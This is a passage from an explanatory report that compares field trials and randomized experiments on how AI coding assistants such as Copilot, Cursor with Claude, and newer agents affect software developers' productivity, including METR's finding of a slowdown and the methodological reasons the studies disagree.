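The evidence on use is stronger. By the end of the study, 81.6% of short-tenure developers had tried Copilot, compared with 72.1% of long-tenure ones, a gap of more than four standard errors. So had 79.2% of junior developers and 74.4% of senior ones. Developers with low prior output started sooner, but by the end a slightly larger share of those with high prior output had tried it.

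Short-tenure developers were also more likely to keep using Copilot after the first month. This could explain part of the gap between their results and those of long-tenure developers, because the analysis counts people as users even after they stop using it. It can't explain the gap between juniors and seniors, who kept using Copilot at similar rates.

Developers with short and long tenure accepted suggestions at nearly the same rate (25.4% and 24.3%), as did juniors and seniors (25.2% and 24.7%). Only the difference by prior output was statistically significant, with less productive developers accepting 25.9% and more productive ones 24.2%. Developers who accept more suggestions don't necessarily benefit more, since they may be checking them less carefully.

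Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they grouped developers by activity. Autocomplete raised commits by 85% among the least active quarter of developers and by 21% among the most active. But the least active averaged only 0.9 commits a week, so they gained less than one a week, while the most active gained about five. Activity on public projects is also a poor measure of experience, because a veteran engineer may work almost entirely on private ones.

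Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, reached the opposite conclusion about experience. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to public code on GitHub from 2019 to 2024. The human examples were mostly functions from 2018, before capable AI tools existed. They made matching AI examples by having one language model describe each function in English and another write a new function from that description.

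Daniotti and colleagues then compared each developer's output in quarters when they used more AI with quarters when they used less, across 100,097 US developers. Going from no AI use to writing 29% of functions with AI, the US average at the end of 2024, was associated with 3.6% more commits. The increase was 6.2% for senior developers. Early-career developers showed no significant gain, even though newcomers used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced. The researchers suggest that experienced developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes.

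That explanation is plausible, but AI use was not random, so busy periods could distort this comparison too. The classifier also makes mistakes, which the authors expect to bias their estimates downwards. Daniotti says in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* that "beginners hardly benefit at all", a stronger claim than the lack of a significant effect supports.

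The two studies also measure experience differently. Daniotti and colleagues count years of activity on GitHub, where a newcomer may be a student working alone. A short-tenure developer at Microsoft has passed the company's hiring process, has colleagues to review the code, and may have programmed for decades elsewhere. Copilot could help such a person find their way around unfamiliar code without helping a beginner who can't tell a good suggestion from a bad one. The conflict is also smaller when both studies are compared on commits. At Microsoft, the gain in commits was 21% for juniors and 16% for seniors, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

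## Comparison with METR's finding that AI slowed developers down

In July 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a trial with the opposite result. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that 16 experienced developers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had cut their time by about 20%.

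### How METR ran the trial

The developers worked on large public software projects they knew well. They had contributed to their project for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether to allow AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and spent about two hours on each.

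On tasks that allowed AI, developers could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and an agent that can search and edit files, and used it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, developers could not use any generative AI, including Copilot. They reported how long they spent on each task, including any changes reviewers asked for, and usually recorded their screens.

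Tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer on average. By chance, they were also slightly harder, judging by the developers' own estimates, and adjusting for this reduces the figure to 19%. In the recordings that the researchers labelled, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output.

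The developers in METR's study had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and the economists and machine-learning experts whom METR asked predicted savings of 39% and 38%. Even after AI had slowed them down, the developers believed it had saved them 20% of their time, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask programmers how much AI helps them.

### Putting the results on one scale

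METR measured time per task, while the companies counted tasks per week. Suppose a developer codes for 20 hours a week and finishes ten tasks, at two hours each. If Copilot raises that to 12.6 tasks in the same 20 hours, each task takes 1.59 hours, or 21% less. If AI makes each task take 19% longer, the developer finishes 8.4 tasks, or 16% fewer.

The conversion is rough because the company trials did not record hours. If developers with Copilot also spent 10% more time coding, perhaps because they enjoyed it more, a 26% rise in tasks would mean only 13% less time on each. Pull requests also differ as a unit from METR's tasks, which developers had to keep to about two hours, splitting up any that were longer.

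The table compares the two results with a trial at Google, discussed below. The last row gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Three companies | Google | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Copilot, 2022–2023 | Google's own coding tools, 2024 | Mostly Cursor with Claude, 2025 |
| Work | Ordinary job | One set task | Developers' own tasks |
| Knowledge of the code | Varied | New to the code | Five years on average |
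| Unit of random assignment | Developers or teams | Developers | Tasks |
| Measure | Pull requests a week | Time on the task | Time on the task |
| Change in time per task | −21% (−32% to −6%), converted | −21% (−40% to +3%) | +19% (+2% to +39%) |

Sampling error is a poor explanation for the gap between the companies' results and METR's, because it would produce a gap this wide less than one time in a thousand if AI had the same effect in both settings. The 26% estimate may well be too high, but even the before-and-after estimate of 6% more pull requests at the same companies would be hard to reconcile with METR's result.

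The effect may differ between settings. A reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimated what repeats of METR's trial might find if results varied as much as they do across trials in medicine and economics. The 95% range ran from 55% less time to 193% more, and the probability of a slowdown was 66% to 79%. The width of that range depends on the assumption borrowed from those fields. Even so, METR's confidence interval is a poor guide to the effect on developers in other settings.

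### Counting tasks and timing them

Becker and colleagues object that earlier field experiments counted lines of code, commits or pull requests, all of which AI can increase without more work getting done. METR's developers defined their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI, so splitting up their work could not raise their measured productivity.

Splitting work into smaller pull requests may explain part of the gap, but to turn a 16% fall in completed tasks into a 26% rise, Copilot users would have had to make 50% more pull requests from the same amount of work. The estimates for Microsoft are noisy, but they suggest that commits per pull request fell only slightly.

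Even when tasks are fixed in advance, the amount of work done on them can vary. METR's developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, so they may have done more than the tasks required. The evidence is mixed, since the developers who reported that their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others.

If counting alone explained the difference, trials that time a set task should find no benefit from AI. *How much does AI impact development speed* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports such a trial, run with 96 Google engineers in summer 2024. Each engineer had to add a service that logged messages from a fake product, starting from ten files of unfamiliar code. Half used AI features that completed code, adapted pasted code to its surroundings, and edited code from plain-English instructions.

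The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 for those without it. After adjusting for seniority and other differences between the engineers, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI cut the time by 21%, the same as the converted figure for Copilot. The unadjusted difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038), but the adjusted one was not (p = 0.086). The researchers acknowledge a risk of bias because Google was testing its own product.

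An earlier timed experiment found a much larger effect. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked developers to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster. Becker and colleagues point out that the models had probably seen a lot of similar code in training, so this result is a weak guide to everyday work.

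The benefit therefore still appears when tasks are timed, so measurement alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But neither experiment timed people on code they already knew well, so counting output could still exaggerate the benefit for that kind of work.

### Who used AI, and how

The 26% figure is an effect on developers who used Copilot because they were invited to, whereas METR measured the effect of being allowed to use AI. This difference can't explain the conflict, because METR's developers used AI on 83.6% of the tasks that allowed it in the labelled recordings, and the researchers found only three cases of cheating in 54 recordings. Dividing METR's 19% slowdown by the difference in AI use, as Cui and colleagues did with the companies' results, would raise it to about 25% and slightly widen the conflict.

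Differences between the users may matter more. Microsoft's developers had to sign up, and those who did probably expected to benefit. METR's developers had volunteered for a paid study, and some said they used AI more than usual because of it. However, those who reported normal use were slowed down by a similar amount.

Assigning tasks rather than people mainly affects precision. Each METR developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill largely cancel out. This is how 16 developers could produce an estimate about as precise, in percentage terms, as one from 4,867 developers. The drawback is that the design misses changes in how people organise their week. If AI makes coding less tiring and a developer takes on an extra task that week, that raises the companies' count of completed tasks but doesn't affect METR's timings. Some METR developers reported that working with AI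 took less effort. This could explain part of the gap, but nobody has measured how much.

The tools also differed. Claude 3.7 could do far more than the Copilot of 2022, so it should have had the advantage. But a developer can ignore a bad autocomplete suggestion in a second, whereas a bad answer from a chat or an agent takes time to prompt for, wait for, read and perhaps repair. METR's developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. A more capable tool can slow people down if they keep giving it work that it can't quite do, and these developers had reason to keep trying because they thought it was helping.

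Lack of practice with Cursor is a less convincing explanation for the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but those who had were slowed down about as much, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

### Experience and familiarity with the code

The estimated effect of AI on Microsoft's long-serving developers is a gain or a loss depending on the method, so Microsoft's data can't support the claim that AI helps beginners and slows down experts. At Google, more senior engineers appeared to gain slightly more from AI, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.71).

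Familiarity with the code is a more likely explanation for the different results than general experience. Google's engineers were also experienced, but the code was new to them, so AI could save them some of the work of finding their way around it. METR's developers had made an average of 1,500 commits to their projects and often already knew what to change. They complained that the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over the years. AI also slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.

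Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five of them, which were the developers' familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, unreliable AI output, the AI's lack of unwritten knowledge about the projects, and the developers' excessive optimism about AI. They warn that the trial was too small to test these separately. Of the five, familiarity seems the most promising explanation for the conflict with the company trials, but those trials did not record how well developers knew the code behind each pull request, so nobody can check this explanation against their data.

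### The second trial

METR revisited its result in a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers came from the first trial, and the other 47 worked on a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer.

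METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new developers (from 15% less to 9% more). An 18% cut means about 22% more tasks in the same hours, which is close to the Copilot figure, but both intervals include a slowdown.

Taken at face value, the change among the returning developers counts against the idea that AI can't help people who know their code well. If AI helped most on small, new projects, the new recruits should have gained more than the returning developers, but their estimated gain was smaller. The difference is only about one standard error, though, so this is a weak test.

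METR itself calls the results unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, which was easier to do because METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour. Of those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back certain tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

METR thinks the trial probably understates the benefit of AI, because the missing people and tasks are likely to be the ones AI helps most. This assumes that developers can tell where AI helps, but in the first trial they were wrong about whether it helped on average. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used the public data to check whether developers could predict where AI would save more time. AI cut the time by an estimated 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least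 an hour, and by 5% on the rest. Developers may therefore have had some idea of where AI helps, but TFD reports no margins of error and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it made the difference larger.

TFD also roughly adjusts for the missing work, which raises the overall saving from 6% to about 20%. The adjustment depends heavily on the one developer with the largest estimated gain and assumes that half the relevant work is missing. TFD presents the 20% as a deliberately high figure, not a best guess.

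Microsoft had an early version of the same problem when its control group began asking for Copilot. Microsoft could withhold the tool until it chose to give in, so the requests shortened the trial and made its estimate less precise, but they did not change who was in it. But METR relied on volunteers, who could leave the study or hold back tasks they wanted to do with AI. METR's comparison is still fair for the tasks they submitted, but those tasks no longer represent their work as a whole.

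Even among submitted tasks, some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandoned the longest ones, working without AI would look faster than it was. Developers who switched to something else while an agent worked also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, and this error could go in either direction. METR is probably right that AI was helping these developers more by early 2026 than it had a year before, but the trial is poor evidence of how much.

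### Comparing one AI model with another

METR considered several new designs, including the companies' approach of assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. That would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but even more of them might refuse to take part if they risked losing AI altogether.

In November 2026, METR tried a way around the refusals. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which every participant had AI, and METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work to make a script for fine-tuning an AI model (training it further) run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached after eight. That is a speed-up of 1.8 times, or 45% less human time.

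This design doesn't require anyone to give up AI, and nobody can hold back a task or split it up to raise a count. Everyone's result is also measured the same way, by the script's speed. Counting only active human time avoids some of the confusion over what to record while an agent works alone, but a company waiting for the finished product would also care about the total time.

The pilot can't measure the benefit of using AI over not using it, which the company trials and METR's earlier trials were both designed to measure. Fable 5 could be 1.8 times as fast as Opus 4.6 whether Opus 4.6 sped people up or slowed them down. The figure also applies to one task with an easily measured goal, and could be different for another task or time limit.

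Measuring the speed-up on a fixed task also leaves out any change in what people choose to work on. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) separates the speed-up on the tasks people used to do, the speed-up on the tasks they do now, and the change in the value of their work. If AI lets a developer make data charts ten times faster, they may make many that were not worth the trouble before. The speed-up on those charts would be tenfold, but the gain in value could be small.
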